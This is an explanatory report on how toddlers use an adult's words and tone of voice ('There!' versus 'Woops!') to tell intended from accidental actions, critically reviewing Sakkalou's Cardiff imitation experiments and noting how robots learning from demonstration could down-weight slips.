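# How toddlers tell accidental from intended actions by voice and emotion, and how robots might use the same cues

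## Accidents, intentions and the signals that mark them

Toddlers, children of about 12 to 36 months, learn about objects by watching what older people do with them and then trying it themselves. They do not copy everything they see, and what they copy depends partly on how people react to their own actions, such as with a satisfied "There!" or a dismayed "Woops!". Developmental psychologists study these reactions because a child who responds to them differently may already understand that some actions are intended and others are accidental. Engineers who train robots by demonstration have a related problem, because anyone who demonstrates a task often enough will sometimes make mistakes.

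In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions* (1998), Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello found that toddlers copied almost twice as many intended actions as accidental ones. In a scene like those they used, an adult sits beside a 16-month-old with a wooden box that has a wheel and a lever on the front. She spins the wheel and says "There!". Then her hand catches the lever, the lever moves, and she says "Woops!". A moment later coloured lights come on. These are the end result, the interesting event that follows the two actions. She then pushes the box over to the child.

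With the sound off, the child would have little evidence of what the person intended. A hand moves a part of the box twice, and the lights come on only after both movements. Either movement might have caused them, or the box might need the two together. Movements in general are poor evidence of a person's intentions. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) point out in *Understanding and sharing intentions* that the same physical movement can be giving an object away, lending it, returning it or getting rid of it, depending on what the person wants.

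People tend to look at what they mean to touch, and their effort often shows, so their bodies give some clues to intention. It is unclear how much of this remains in these experiments, because the adult hits the lever on purpose and only acts out an accident. Sakkalou (2007) repeated the experiment in a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, *Fourteen- to 18-Month-Olds Infer Intentions From Intonation*, and included a small check. A coder watched six of the videos without sound and judged from the adult's actions and face which actions she had intended. The coder was right 58% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%, and the toddlers' choices showed no reliable link with the coder's judgements. The check used only one coder and six videos, and it cannot rule out small cues in the movement that toddlers pick up and an adult misses.

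### Goals, intentions and accidents

Tomasello and colleagues define goals, intentions and results separately, which makes the problem easier to handle. A goal is a state of affairs that a person wants and holds in mind, such as an open box. An intention is the plan of action the person commits to in pursuit of the goal, so it includes both a means and an end. Someone cutting up a box can therefore intend to open it or to make kindling. The result is the state of the world after the action, which may be unchanged.

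Their model is the thermostat, which compares a room's temperature with a set value and switches the heating on or off. A person likewise acts, then compares the result with the goal. The action succeeds if the two match. It fails if it does not bring about what the person wanted, and it is an accident if it brings about something the person did not intend. The person often reacts with happiness at success, disappointment at failure or surprise at an accident. This reaction is useful to a toddler, who cannot observe the comparison itself. A marker is a word, tone or facial expression that shows whether the person meant to do what they just did.

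This scheme treats an accident as a kind of non-success, which leaves no room for lucky accidents. For this report, it is clearer to separate the action from its result. An intended action is one the person meant to do, whether or not it brought the result they wanted. An accidental action is one the person did not mean to do, whether its result was good or bad. (An intention can also exist without any action. Following the psychologists Malle, Moses and Baldwin, Sakkalou treats intention as a state of mind and intentionality as a quality of the action.) Each kind of action has two possible kinds of result, which gives four cases.

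| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended action** | A parent pours milk into a bottle, and the bottle fills. | A parent twists the lid of a jar, and the lid stays stuck. |
| **Accidental action** | A parent with full arms bumps the light switch, and the dark hallway lights up. | A parent hurries to fill a bottle, misses, and spills milk on the floor. |

The spilt milk example comes from *Understanding Intentions and Goals*, a training module from I-LABS at the University of Washington, and it doesn't fit neatly into its table cell. The parent meant to pour the milk, but not onto the floor. By the definitions of Tomasello and colleagues, the event is both a failed attempt, because the bottle is empty, and an accident, because the milk ended up on the floor. Many everyday mishaps fit both definitions.

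"Woops!" is hard to interpret because lack of intention, failure and displeasure usually occur together, though any one can occur without the other two. A parent who spills milk did not mean to, has failed to get what she wanted, and is annoyed. A parent who bumps a light switch did not mean to either, but nothing has failed and nobody minds. A parent who can't open a stuck lid has failed at something she fully intended, and she may be laughing. A parent who tips sour milk down the sink and grimaces at the smell is displeased, although she meant to do it and succeeded.

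A toddler who had heard "Woops!" only over spills could take it to mean "she didn't mean that", "that didn't work" or "that was nasty". All three are reasons to spin the wheel on the box and leave the lever alone, so we can't tell from the child's choice which meaning the child has in mind. Only cases like the stuck lid and the lucky bump could show which it is.

The ordinary meaning of "oops" does not settle the matter either. According to the blog On Assholes, the philosopher David Kaplan holds that a person who says "oops" displays, roughly, that they have observed a minor mishap. But a mishap is normally both unintended and unwelcome, so even a toddler who had mastered the word would have learned a signal for both at once. LibreTexts' *Expressive meaning*, a section of an online textbook, classes "oops" with "ouch" among words that express a feeling or reaction rather than describe it.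 People say "ouch" almost as a reflex, even when alone, but the form of such words is specific to a language, so children have to learn it. A child too young to know the word can still hear how an adult says it.

### Tone of voice and emotion

Prosody is the pitch, loudness and timing of speech, as distinct from its words. The two can conflict, as when a sarcastic speaker uses words of praise in a tone that does not express praise. Pitch comes from the vibration of the vocal cords, and researchers measure it in hertz, the number of times the sound wave repeats per second. The pitch contour is the rise and fall of pitch over an utterance.

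In speech to small children, pitch contours seem to vary consistently with the speaker's meaning. Sakkalou reports research by the psychologist Anne Fernald on mothers who spoke English, German, French or Italian. When they expressed approval, their pitch tended to be high on average and wide in range, rising and then falling. Their prohibitions were lower and flatter. Sakkalou also draws on the linguist Alan Cruttenden, who associates a rise followed by a fall with finality and completeness, and a plain rise with something unfinished. If he is right, the contour alone might mark an action as completed and intended, even when the voice sounds no happier than it does after an accident.

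That possibility matters because of valence, which is how positive or negative an emotional expression is, whether in the face or the voice. In Sakkalou's version of the experiment, the adult said "There" in a purposeful, satisfied tone and "Whoops" in a dissatisfied, surprised one, so the two markers differed in valence as well as in what they implied about intention. Tomasello and colleagues link surprise with accidents and disappointment with failed attempts, so by their account the "Whoops" tone combined two different signals.

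Sakkalou argues that recognising an emotion takes less than understanding what caused it. A child can hear that an adult is unhappy without knowing why, and needs a further step to conclude that "she did not mean to do that". Recognising the emotion might be enough to influence what the child copies. *Imitation*, a review of the field by Meltzoff and Williamson (2013), describes experiments in which toddlers watched one adult do something harmless to an object and a second adult respond with an angry outburst. The toddlers were reluctant to copy the action while the angry adult was looking at them, and readier to copy it once she had left the room or could not see them. They held back because of her displeasure, even though the first adult had clearly meant to do the action.

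### Kinds of copying

Definitions of imitation also vary. Sieber, Czarnomski and colleagues (2025), in *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation*, distinguish a broad definition, copying any observed behaviour, from a narrow one, which requires the child to copy the means another person used in order to reach that person's goal. The narrow definition has a respectable theory behind it, and their data give it modest support. They tracked the eyes of 104 twelve-month-olds while an experimenter took a hat off a toy pig and put it back on. Imitation was related to how early the children looked at where the hat was going, though their general cognitive development explained part of the link.

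The broad definition of imitation is better for the box with the wheel and the lever, because the narrow one assumes the understanding that the experiment is meant to test. Imitation here means copying an action one has seen someone do, and selective imitation means copying some of those actions and leaving out others.

Two other kinds of social learning can look much the same to an observer. In emulation, the learner tries to get the same result without copying the actions that produced it. Sakkalou, following the psychologists Want and Harris, defines emulation more broadly, as learning about the properties of objects and about cause and effect. In her example, a chimpanzee watches termites come out of a mound on a stick. It may learn that something long and thin will get termites out, and then choose its own tool. In stimulus enhancement, which is more basic still, an object becomes interesting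 to the learner because somebody has just handled it.

A toddler who was emulating would want the box's lights to come on and might press anything that moved. Stimulus enhancement would draw the child to the wheel and the lever alike, since the adult touched both. The main strength of the design is that neither process gives the child a reason to prefer the wheel. The wheel could still be more fun than the lever, or the child could favour whichever action came last before the lights. Sakkalou dealt with this by varying which action on a toy went with which word, and which action came first. That leaves the marker to explain the preference, although it could work simply by making one part of the box seem nicer than the other.

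Meltzoff and Williamson distinguish this design from another well-known test of intention, in which toddlers complete an act that an adult has tried and failed to do. In that test, the child never sees the intended act and has to work it out. In the "There!" and "Woops!" design, the child sees both acts and only has to choose between them.

### How a machine learns from demonstration

Learning from demonstration means training a robot or program to act by giving it examples of a person doing the task. In the simplest version, the system records the situation at each moment (a camera image, the position of the arm) and what the person did next. Training then adjusts a program, called a policy, until its output in each recorded situation is as close as possible to what the person did. In symbols, training minimises the sum over all moments *t* of *w*(*t*) × *d*(π(*s*(*t*)), *a*(*t*)). Here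 *s*(*t*) is the situation, *a*(*t*) is the person's action, π(*s*(*t*)) is the policy's action, *d* measures the gap between the two actions, and *w*(*t*) is the weight given to that moment, which is always 1 in the simplest version. A moment when the hand catches the lever then counts as much as a moment when it spins the wheel, so a policy that reproduces both fits the data better than one that leaves the lever alone. Many clean demonstrations will dilute a rare slip, but that doesn't help a robot that has only one or two to learn from. Keeping the slip out of the policy requires lowering its weight. A person could cut the bad stretches from the recordings, or software could detect the "Woops!" and set the weight of the preceding second or so close to zero. Checking whether the demonstration succeeded would not be enough, because the lights came on anyway.

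## Imitation experiments with "There!" and "Woops!"

A toddler who is handed the box can't tell from the lights alone which movement to copy, and a robot learning from a recording has the same problem. Carpenter and colleagues tested whether toddlers would use the adult's voice to decide.

### The 1998 experiment

Twenty children between 14 and 18 months old watched two-step demonstrations like the one with the wheel and the lever, and after each one they could try to produce the end result themselves. Sakkalou, who modelled her own delivery on the one used in this study, describes a falling pitch for the intended actions and a rising pitch for the accidental ones.

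The adult demonstrated two actions in one of three patterns: accidental then intended, intended then accidental, or both marked as intended. The third pattern helps show whether toddlers leave out an action because they can't remember two. If they copy both actions after hearing "There!" twice, but only one when the other is marked with "Woops!", poor memory is an unlikely reason for skipping the accident. D'Entremont and Yazbek (2007), in *Imitation of Intentional and Accidental Actions by Children with Autism*, kept this pattern when they gave the task to autistic children.

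Because the toddlers imitated almost two intended actions for each accidental one, Carpenter and colleagues concluded that children under 18 months "may understand something about the intentions of other persons". They drop the "may" in the next sentence of their abstract, where they call this understanding the first step toward adult-like social cognition and say that it underlies language learning. The experiment supports the cautious version better. The toddlers clearly treated the two actions differently, but they could have come to do so in several ways, some of which have little to do with intentions.

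### The Cardiff replication

In her replication, Sakkalou tested 22 toddlers, 10 boys and 12 girls, with an average age of about 16 and a half months. Seventeen came to a laboratory at Cardiff University and five took part in a children's café. She excluded another 11 children: four because English was their second language, two because they became restless, and five because the experimenter made a mistake, a parent interfered or a toy failed. Losing a third of the children is a lot for such a small study, but most of the reasons have no obvious connection with what a child would have copied.

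The toys were wooden boxes with plastic and iron parts, one for a warm-up and four for the test. The experimenter moved the parts on the front with her left hand and secretly triggered the end result from behind with her right, so neither of the two actions on the front caused it. On one toy, for example, she rolled one part and pushed another, and a puppet danced in a window half a second to a second later.

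Each child sat on their mother's lap and began with the warm-up toy. The experimenter did a single action, without any marker, and music played. If the child hesitated, the experimenter asked, "Can you make it work?", and if that failed, she guided the child's hands. The toddlers could learn from this that the toys would respond to them, but they might also have learned that one action was enough.

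The experimenter did the two actions on each test toy quickly, to make the accident believable, and kept her face pleasant but neutral. She might roll the first part and say "There!", then push the second and say "Woops!", after which the puppet danced. The child then had a turn. The experimenter repeated the demonstration and the child had a second turn, which made eight turns over the four toys.

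The intended action came first on two of the toys and second on the other two. Sakkalou also varied which movement came first, so the puppet toy had four versions, with rolling either first or second and either intended or accidental. Any preference for rolling should therefore roughly cancel out across the whole group. She left out the pattern with two intended actions, so her results can't show whether toddlers would have done more with the toys if they had never heard "Woops!".

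### How the scores add up

Sakkalou scored every turn from video, recording whether the child did only the intended action, only the accidental action, both in the order shown, both in the reverse order, or neither. A second coder, who was new to the study, scored six of the videos. The two sets of scores agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

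| What the child did | Average share of turns | Equivalent out of eight turns | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action only | 51.63% | 4.1 | Intended total |
| Accidental action only | 32.27% | 2.6 | Accidental total |
| Both, in the order shown | 8.71% | 0.7 | Both totals |
| Both, in the reverse order | 7.39% | 0.6 | Both totals |

The four shares add up to 100%, which leaves no room for turns on which the child did neither action. The percentages therefore describe only the turns on which the child did something. Turns with both actions count towards each total:

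- Intended: 51.63 + 8.71 + 7.39 = 67.73%
- Accidental: 32.27 + 8.71 + 7.39 = 48.37%

The toddlers did the intended action on about two thirds of their turns and the accidental one on nearly half. Toddlers who ignored the markers and picked one action at random would do each action on 50% of turns. Those who copied everything would do both actions every time, and those who followed the markers perfectly would always do the intended action and never the accidental one. When the Cardiff toddlers did just one action, it was the intended one about 62% of the time, which is better than the 50% expected from random choice but much closer to that than to perfect selection.

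Some of the accidental actions the toddlers performed may not have been copies. Toddlers tend to push and pull whatever moves, and Sakkalou had no comparison group that received the toys without a demonstration, so it is hard to separate copying from ordinary play for either action. The experiment can still measure the toddlers' preference between the two actions.

The children did both actions on only 16% of turns, and when they did, they reversed the order almost as often as they kept it. Toddlers who simply copied everything the adult did would have done both actions in the order shown on most turns.

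Sakkalou reports two tests of the preference, one on the totals and one on the turns with a single action. They are close to being the same test. Because the four shares add up to 100%, the intended total is whatever remains after taking away the accident-only share, and the accidental total is whatever remains after taking away the intended-only share. The gap is 19.36 percentage points either way. The results were *F*(1, 20) = 7.22 and *t*(21) = 2.75. If toddlers had no preference, a gap this large would turn up a little more than 1% of the time. (The thesis puts it below 1%, which is slightly generous, but nothing hangs on the difference.)

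The size of the preference is much less certain than its existence. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the second test runs from about 5 to 34 percentage points, so the true gap could be slight or large. The Cardiff totals give a ratio of 1.4 to 1, well below the "almost twice" reported in 1998, but the studies, with 20 children in one and 22 in the other, are too small to conclude much from that difference.

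The gap between a child's intended and accidental scores also varied a good deal. It averaged 19 points, and the same test implies a standard deviation of about 33. If the gaps followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of the toddlers would have copied the accident more often than the intended action. Some of that spread must be luck, since each child had only eight turns, but the group average is weak evidence about any one toddler.

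### Differences with age

Toddlers develop quickly between 14 and 18 months, so a preference in the whole group might come mainly from its older members. Sakkalou split her group at 16 months and 15 days and found no reliable difference between the younger and older toddlers, *F*(1, 20) = 3.09. However, the test compared the groups on their combined intended and accidental scores. A turn with one action adds the same amount to that combined score whichever action the child chose, so the groups could differ only if one of them did both actions more often. Older toddlers could have been far more selective than younger ones without affecting the result. A test of selectivity would have to compare the gap between intended and accidental scores in the two groups, which Sakkalou does not report for this experiment.

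Parents' reports suggest a gradual change over a longer period. In *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues (2021) drew on the 1998 experiment for a survey question asking parents whether their child understands what it means for others to make mistakes, such as dropping a plate by accident. From the answers, they estimated that a quarter of children understand this by 16 to 17 months, half by 18 to 19 months and three quarters by 22 to 23 months. Children became aware of their own mistakes earlier, half of them by 12 to 13 months.

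By these estimates, most of the toddlers in the imitation experiments were too young to understand other people's mistakes. Parents may need to see more than a slight preference for one part of a toy before they say a child understands mistakes, or they may not notice the early signs. The average in the experiments may also mix toddlers who respond to the markers with others who don't yet. Or the toddlers may have responded to something simpler than the idea of a mistake.

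### When the accident comes last

In every Cardiff demonstration, the end result followed the second action. When the intended action came first, the puppet danced just after the experimenter said "Whoops!". Things that happen right after an action are often its effects, so a toddler who wanted to see the puppet dance again had a good reason to copy the accident, and might still have understood that the adult had slipped. Copying the accidental action is therefore poor evidence that a child missed the marker.

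When the accident came first, the experimenter did one action and said "Whoops!", then did the other and said "There!", and the puppet danced. The intended action was also the last one, so in this order a toddler could choose it based on timing alone.

A simple model shows why it matters that each child saw both orders. Suppose that the toddler does one action per turn and would otherwise choose at random. Let *m* be the number of percentage points that the marker adds to the chance of choosing the intended action, and *t* the number that timing adds to the chance of choosing whichever action came last. Then the chance of choosing the intended action is:

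- 50 + *m* + *t*, when the intended action comes last
- 50 + *m* − *t*, when the accident comes last

The average of the two is 50 + *m*, because timing cancels out. On the Cardiff turns with a single action, the average was about 61.5%, so *m* is about 11.5 points. If *t* were equally large, the toddlers would have chosen the intended action 73% of the time when it came last and 50% of the time when it came first. They would have seemed to understand the marker only when the intended action came last, even though the marker influenced them equally in both orders.

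Sakkalou combined the two orders in her analysis, so the size of the timing effect in this experiment is unknown. The overall preference for intended actions still stands, because timing alone would have produced equal totals for intended and accidental actions. But the accidental total of 48% is harder to interpret, since part of it could come from toddlers who were working out what made the puppet dance.

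### What the toy did on the child's turn

The second complication is feedback. On the child's turn in Cardiff, the experimenter made the end result happen only if the child had done the intended action, whether or not the child had also done the accidental one. A toddler who rolled the part that had gone with "There!" saw the puppet a second or two later, while one who only pushed the part that had gone with "Whoops!" did not.

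Since children had two turns with each toy, the first turn could teach them what to do on the second. A toddler who ignored the experimenter's voice and did one action per turn would pick the intended action half the time on the first turn. If the puppet appeared, the toddler would repeat the action, and if it didn't, the toddler would try the other part. The second turn would then always be correct, and the toddler would average 75% over both turns without understanding accidents.

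Real toddlers are less consistent, but the Cardiff result does not require consistency. If they chose at random on first turns and picked the intended action on 73% of second turns, their average would be 61.5%, the figure Sakkalou found. Learning from the toy could therefore, in principle, account for the whole preference. A child might also notice more gradually, over four toys, that the part that goes with "There!" is the one that works. The child would then be learning about the marker during the experiment rather than already understanding it.

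This is only a calculation, and there is no direct evidence that the toddlers learned in this way. Looking at first turns alone would be an obvious check, especially the first turn of the session, before the child has had any feedback from a test toy. Sakkalou did this for a later version with Greek words but not for the English version. The 1998 finding may have the same weakness, depending on what made those toys respond to the child. If either action was enough, the children could not have learned from the toys to prefer the intended one.

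Sakkalou's choice was still reasonable. The children would probably have lost interest well before the eighth turn if the toy had never worked for them. If it had worked after either action, those who copied the accident would have been rewarded and encouraged to do it again. Any response the experimenter gives will teach the child something, so the cleanest evidence comes from the turns before the first response.

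### Watching without sound

Toddlers might not have needed the markers if the adult's movements gave the accident away. To check this, Sakkalou had a viewer watch the videos without sound, and the viewer identified the intended action 58% of the time. The six videos should contain 48 demonstrations. If the viewer judged all of them, 58% is 28 correct, and guessing would get about 24. The viewer's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 44% to 72%.

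Sakkalou also compared the viewer's judgements with the children's choices. The toddlers responded correctly 57% of the time on demonstrations that the viewer judged correctly, and 40% of the time on those the viewer got wrong. We would expect a difference in this direction if the viewer and the toddlers had picked up some of the same visible cues, but it is well within the range of chance for so few demonstrations (*p* was about 0.26). Sakkalou takes the result to suggest that the toddlers were focusing on the words, which goes too far because failing to find a link in a small sample is weak evidence that no link exists.

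The check makes it unlikely that the acted accidents looked obviously different from the intended actions, because an adult looking for the difference should then have done much better than 58%. The experimenter's face can't have been very revealing either, since the viewer was judging that as well. This matters because Sakkalou cites work by Olineck and Poulin-Dubois as evidence that infants can infer intentions from faces. There could still have been smaller cues, such as a slight difference in the speed of the hand.

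In other tasks, the movement itself shows that an action was accidental. *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, a study of how Tonkean macaques understand human actions, describes an experiment in which children of two and three, chimpanzees and orangutans first learned that a small object showed which of three boxes to choose to find food. The experimenter then placed the object on one box deliberately and dropped it on another by accident. All three species chose the deliberately marked box more often, although a similar experiment with chimpanzees found no such preference. The children were older than the Cardiff toddlers, and dropping something looks different from putting it down. The toy experiments removed most of that visible difference, which is why the voice matters so much in them.

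The voice carried both a word and a tone, so Sakkalou concludes only that the toddlers used one or both. In her next experiment, she changed the words to Greek to test whether the tone alone was enough to guide them.

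## Experiments on tone of voice alone

English-learning toddlers may well have heard "whoops" many times before the experiment. Sakkalou tested whether they needed the familiar word by keeping the same toys and procedure but having the experimenter say "Ochi" and "Nato" instead of "Whoops" and "There". In Greek, *ochi* means "no" and *na to* means roughly "there it is". According to Medical Xpress (2012), none of the toddlers had been exposed to Greek before, so they could only use the tone to work out what the experimenter had meant to do.

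One meaningless word can be more appealing than another, so the experimenter varied which word went with which tone. For 21 of the 41 toddlers, she said "Nato" in a satisfied, falling tone after intended actions and "Ochi" in a surprised, dissatisfied, rising tone after accidents. For the other 20, she swapped the words and kept the tones. Any preference for the sound of "Nato" would then affect the two groups in opposite directions and roughly cancel out in the average.

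The toddlers did the intended action on 75.37% of their turns and the accidental one on 47.58%. This gap of 28 percentage points is larger than the 19-point gap in the English version, but a difference of that size between two small experiments could easily be due to chance. The toddlers did not do measurably worse without familiar words. There were also few clues in the movements, since a viewer who watched 12 of the videos without sound identified the intended action 48% of the time, which is about chance level.

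Sakkalou and her supervisor, Merideth Gattis, published this work in 2012 as *Infants infer intentions from prosody*. Jarrett (2012), in *Babies can tell whether you made a mistake or not*, reports that the published samples were 28 toddlers for the English words and 56 for the Greek, compared with 22 and 41 in the thesis. The samples probably overlap, so the thesis and the paper shouldn't count as two separate findings. The detailed percentages here come from the thesis.

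The published result with Greek words applies only to toddlers older than 16 months, but some summaries do not state this limit. Medical Xpress reports that the toddlers copied intended actions equally often in both languages and does not mention age. In their review of the wider field, *Prosody in the Auditory and Visual Domains*, Esteve-Gibert and Guellaï (2018) write that toddlers can tell accidents from intended actions by prosody at around 15 months, which is younger than the published result supports.

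### Age and the first turn

In the thesis, Sakkalou split the Greek-word group by age at 16 months and 8 days. The older toddlers did only the intended action on 57% of all their turns and only the accidental one on 20%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The younger toddlers did only the intended action on 47% of turns and only the accidental one on 30%, but this difference was not reliable (*p* ≈ 0.10).

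The percentages suggest that the ability appears at about 16 months, but they don't establish a change with age. A direct test of whether the younger and older halves differed in their preference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* was about 0.07). The younger toddlers' gap of 17 points was also close to the 19 points that counted as a success in the English version.

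The first turn of the session is more informative, because no test toy has yet rewarded the child for choosing the intended action. Sakkalou reports the results as proportions, but the counts below reproduce both those proportions and her test statistics. They imply that 36 of the 41 toddlers acted on that turn.

| First turn | Intended only | Accidental only | Both actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older half | 12 (.63) | 3 (.15) | 4 |
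| Younger half | 4 (.24) | 8 (.47) | 5 |
| All toddlers | 16 (.44) | 11 (.30) | 9 |

The whole group showed no reliable preference on the first turn. The older half preferred the intended action by 12 to 3. The younger half leaned towards the accident by 8 to 4, which could easily be chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a *p* of about 0.02 for the difference between the two halves, so the age difference is clearer on the first turn than over the whole session.

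Sakkalou writes that children could perform the task from the first trial, and calls this a critical finding because it shows that they were not learning during the experiment. This is a fair reading of the results for the older half of the children. The younger half showed no preference for the intended action at first but a modest one on average over the session, as we would expect if they were learning from the toys. Chance could also produce this pattern, because the first trial gives only one choice from each of 12 children.

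### Videos that showed only a hand

A live experimenter can't say a word in exactly the same way hundreds of times, and her face is in view while she says it. Sakkalou therefore filmed the demonstrations with only an arm and hand visible and added the same two recordings to every film. The hand worked one part of the toy, let go and paused beside it while the word played, then moved to the other part. The actions were about four seconds apart, a slower pace than in the live version, to give younger toddlers time to take them in. After each film, the experimenter put the real toy on the table for the child to try.

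To choose the recordings, Sakkalou asked 20 adults to judge 40 utterances as intentional or accidental. She picked a "Nato" that 85% of them heard as intentional and an "Ochi" that all of them heard as accidental. This made the tones consistent, but "Nato" now always went with the intended action, so a child who liked the word itself would seem to prefer intended actions. The live experiment had guarded against this by swapping which word went with which action.

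Twenty toddlers, averaging about 17 and a half months old, did the intended action on 79.11% of turns and the accidental one on 52.68%. Toddlers often copy less from video than from a live person, so a 26-point gap is impressive for a video that showed only a hand. These toddlers may have had some practice, though, because they had already taken part in a pilot study that used one of the toys.

The results were weaker in 20 toddlers of about 14 months, who did the intended action on 71.25% of turns and the accidental one on 55.63%. That difference just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.046). They did only the intended action on 41.07% of turns and only the accidental one on 27.94%, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.09). As in the English version, the two tests are nearly the same, and together they give borderline evidence that 14-month-olds can tell intended from accidental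 actions.

One toy, called Rudolf, had a ring on a string to pull and a less noticeable box lid to lift, and most of the older toddlers pulled the ring whatever the voice had indicated. Sakkalou suspected that they hadn't noticed the lid in the film. She had a good reason to leave the toy out, because a toy that almost everyone uses in the same way can't reveal a preference, but she decided to do so after seeing the results. The overall finding was reliable with or without Rudolf, but leaving it out changed the result for demonstrations that ended with the accident. With Rudolf included, the older toddlers did only the intended action on 41% of those turns and only the accidental one on 27%, and the difference was not reliable. Without it, the figure for the accidental action fell to 15% and the difference became reliable. Halfway through the study of 14-month-olds, Sakkalou brought the toy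 back with a black handle on the lid to match the ring.

### Which part the child tried first

The table gives the results by the order of the actions in the film, without Rudolf for the older group. Some rows do not add up to exactly 100%.

| Age and order shown | Intended only | Accidental only | Accidental, then intended | Intended, then accidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 months, intended action last | 53.75% | 14.15% | 23.35% | 11.25% |
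| 17 months, accident last | 41.25% | 15.00% | 32.50% | 10.85% |
| 14 months, intended action last | 45.42% | 24.17% | 17.50% | 12.92% |
| 14 months, accident last | 37.50% | 31.25% | 13.75% | 17.50% |

On turns with a single action, the 17-month-olds reliably preferred the intended action, whether it came first or last. The 14-month-olds showed no reliable preference in either order. Their preference was only slight when the accident came last, the order in which timing favours the accident.

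The columns for both actions show a problem that can't be seen in the columns for single actions. The 17-month-olds did the accidental action and then the intended one on about 28% of turns, but the reverse on only 11%, whichever order they had seen. This could be because the toys, as in the live version, responded only to the intended action. A child who started with that action soon had a puppet to watch, while one who started with the accidental action kept the toy for another five to seven seconds, unless they looked up for the result. That usually gave them time to try the other part.

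A toddler who ignores the voice could still appear to have a strong understanding of accidents, just by picking a part at random and trying until something happens. On half the turns, this child would do only the intended action. On the other half, the child would do the accidental action, get no result and move on to the intended one. The child would therefore score 50% for the intended action alone and zero for the accidental action alone.

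The part a child tried first is a fairer measure, and it can be worked out from the table by adding each single action to the pair that began with it. The 17-month-olds started with the intended action on about 58% of turns and the 14-month-olds on about 57%. Both figures are above 50%, but the averages alone can't show whether either is reliable. When the accident came last, the 17-month-olds' figure was only 52%. The large difference between the two ages almost disappears on this measure, so some of the older toddlers' apparent advantage may come from their persistence in trying the other part when the first did nothing.

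The same difficulty affects the first turn in the live experiment. Of the 19 older toddlers, 12 did only the intended action on that turn, 3 did only the accidental one, and 4 did both. Depending on how those four started, between 12 and 16 of the toddlers tried the intended action first. Guessing would often produce a split like 12 to 7, but rarely one like 16 to 3. The first turn still favours the view that older toddlers used the tone, but less strongly than the 12 to 3 split suggests.

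### The sound of an accident

Sakkalou measured 58 intended and 58 accidental markers from 29 of the live sessions, as well as the two recordings for the films.

| Feature | Live markers | Recorded markers |
|---|---|---|
| Average pitch | Intended higher | Intended higher (374 Hz against 337 Hz) |
| Pitch range | Accidental wider | Intended wider (212 to 487 Hz against 282 to 394 Hz) |
| Loudness | Intended louder | No averages given |
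| Duration | Intended longer | Intended longer |
| Contour | Intended falls, accidental rises | Intended rises and then levels off, accidental is flat with a short gap |

Neither pitch contour nor pitch range marked accidents consistently across the live sessions and the recordings. Contour had seemed the most likely general signal, given Cruttenden's link between a plain rise and something unfinished, but the accidental marker rose only in the live sessions. In the recordings it stayed flat, and the intended marker rose instead. The wider pitch range also switched from the accidental marker in the live sessions to the intended one in the recordings.

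A rising voice has other uses, so a toddler who took every rise as a sign of an accident would often be wrong. Sakkalou cites work by Hoicka and Gattis in which parents used a rising pitch when reading their children a humorous book, perhaps to show that something in the story was not quite right. Esteve-Gibert and Guellaï describe Italian-learning children of 12 to 18 months who tended to use a rising pitch when they pointed at something they wanted.

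In both sets, the accidental marker is on average lower in pitch and shorter than the intentional one. The pitch difference between the recordings is small, a little under two semitones (a semitone is the step from one piano key to the next). Sakkalou suggests that the short duration might have made the accident sound abrupt.

The intended marker, which was higher, longer and, in the live sessions, louder, may instead have drawn more attention to the part of the toy that the adult had just touched. The design was supposed to rule out this effect, called stimulus enhancement, by having the adult handle both parts. That works only if the two markers attract attention equally, and the live ones probably did not. According to Jarrett, other research has found that older infants prefer prosody that directs their attention, while younger ones prefer comforting prosody. If so, attention could help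 explain why the effect is stronger in older toddlers. Testing this would require an accidental marker that is louder, longer and higher than the intended one. Sakkalou later used an accidental tone that was higher and longer, and the preference disappeared, but she had also chosen the two tones to sound equally positive, so that result doesn't show whether attention explains the effect.

Children this young probably don't rely on pitch alone. *Development in Children's Interpretation of Pitch Cues to Emotions* (Quam and Swingley, 2011) tested 118 children between two and five, and only the four- and five-year-olds consistently used pitch alone to judge emotion. Judging an emotion is a different task from choosing a part of a toy, and may be harder, but it would still be odd if 16-month-olds relied on a cue that three-year-olds struggle to use. They more likely respond to several features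 together, as Sakkalou also proposes. In that case, no single measurement, such as a pitch above some number of hertz, would be enough to identify an accident.

### What younger infants hear in a pointing gesture

Infants respond to prosody well before 16 months when an adult is trying to communicate with them. An adult who points at a toy may want the child to hand it over, be sharing an interest in it, or be telling the child that something is hidden there. *Twelve-month-olds understand social intentions based on prosody and gesture shape* (Esteve-Gibert, Prieto and Liszkowski, 2017) tested whether infants can tell these purposes apart without clues from the situation.

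In the first experiment, the infants' caregivers pointed, using a different tone and hand shape for each purpose. In the second, trained experimenters used three set patterns of tone and hand shape, always with the same words. In both, the infants mostly offered the object when the adult was requesting it, looked at it when the adult was sharing an interest, and searched when the adult was telling them about something hidden.

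These infants were four months younger than the toddlers who succeeded with the Greek words, so it is less likely that the younger toddlers in Cardiff failed because they could not hear the difference between the tones. The pointing task was easier, partly because the hand shape changed along with the voice, so the infants never had to rely on tone of voice alone. The adult was also speaking to them and wanted a particular response, whereas the experimenter who said "Ochi" over a toy was reacting to her own mistake, and the child had to work out how that related to the toy.

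## Whether toddlers read the intention or only the emotion

The intended marker sounded satisfied and the accidental one dissatisfied, so the Cardiff toddlers could have done well by copying actions followed by a pleasant sound and not copying those followed by an unpleasant one. On the valence account, toddlers follow this rule, which does not require knowing that people have plans or that an action can go against those plans. On the intention account, the toddler infers from the tone that the adult did not mean to push that part, and gives the push less weight when working out how to use the toy.

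Sakkalou acknowledges that the valence account could also explain her results, and it is a serious rival because the abilities it requires appear early. She cites work by Fernald in which five-month-olds could tell positive from negative voices. By 12 months, infants also act on such signals. *Emotional Eavesdropping* (Repacholi and Meltzoff, 2007) reviews experiments in which infants of that age played with a strange new toy if their mother looked pleased about it, but held back if she showed fear. Infants who saw a neutral expression often behaved like those who saw a pleased one, so most of the effect came from the unpleasant signals. In the Cardiff experiments, "Whoops!" may likewise have put toddlers off one part of the toy, while "There!" had very little effect.

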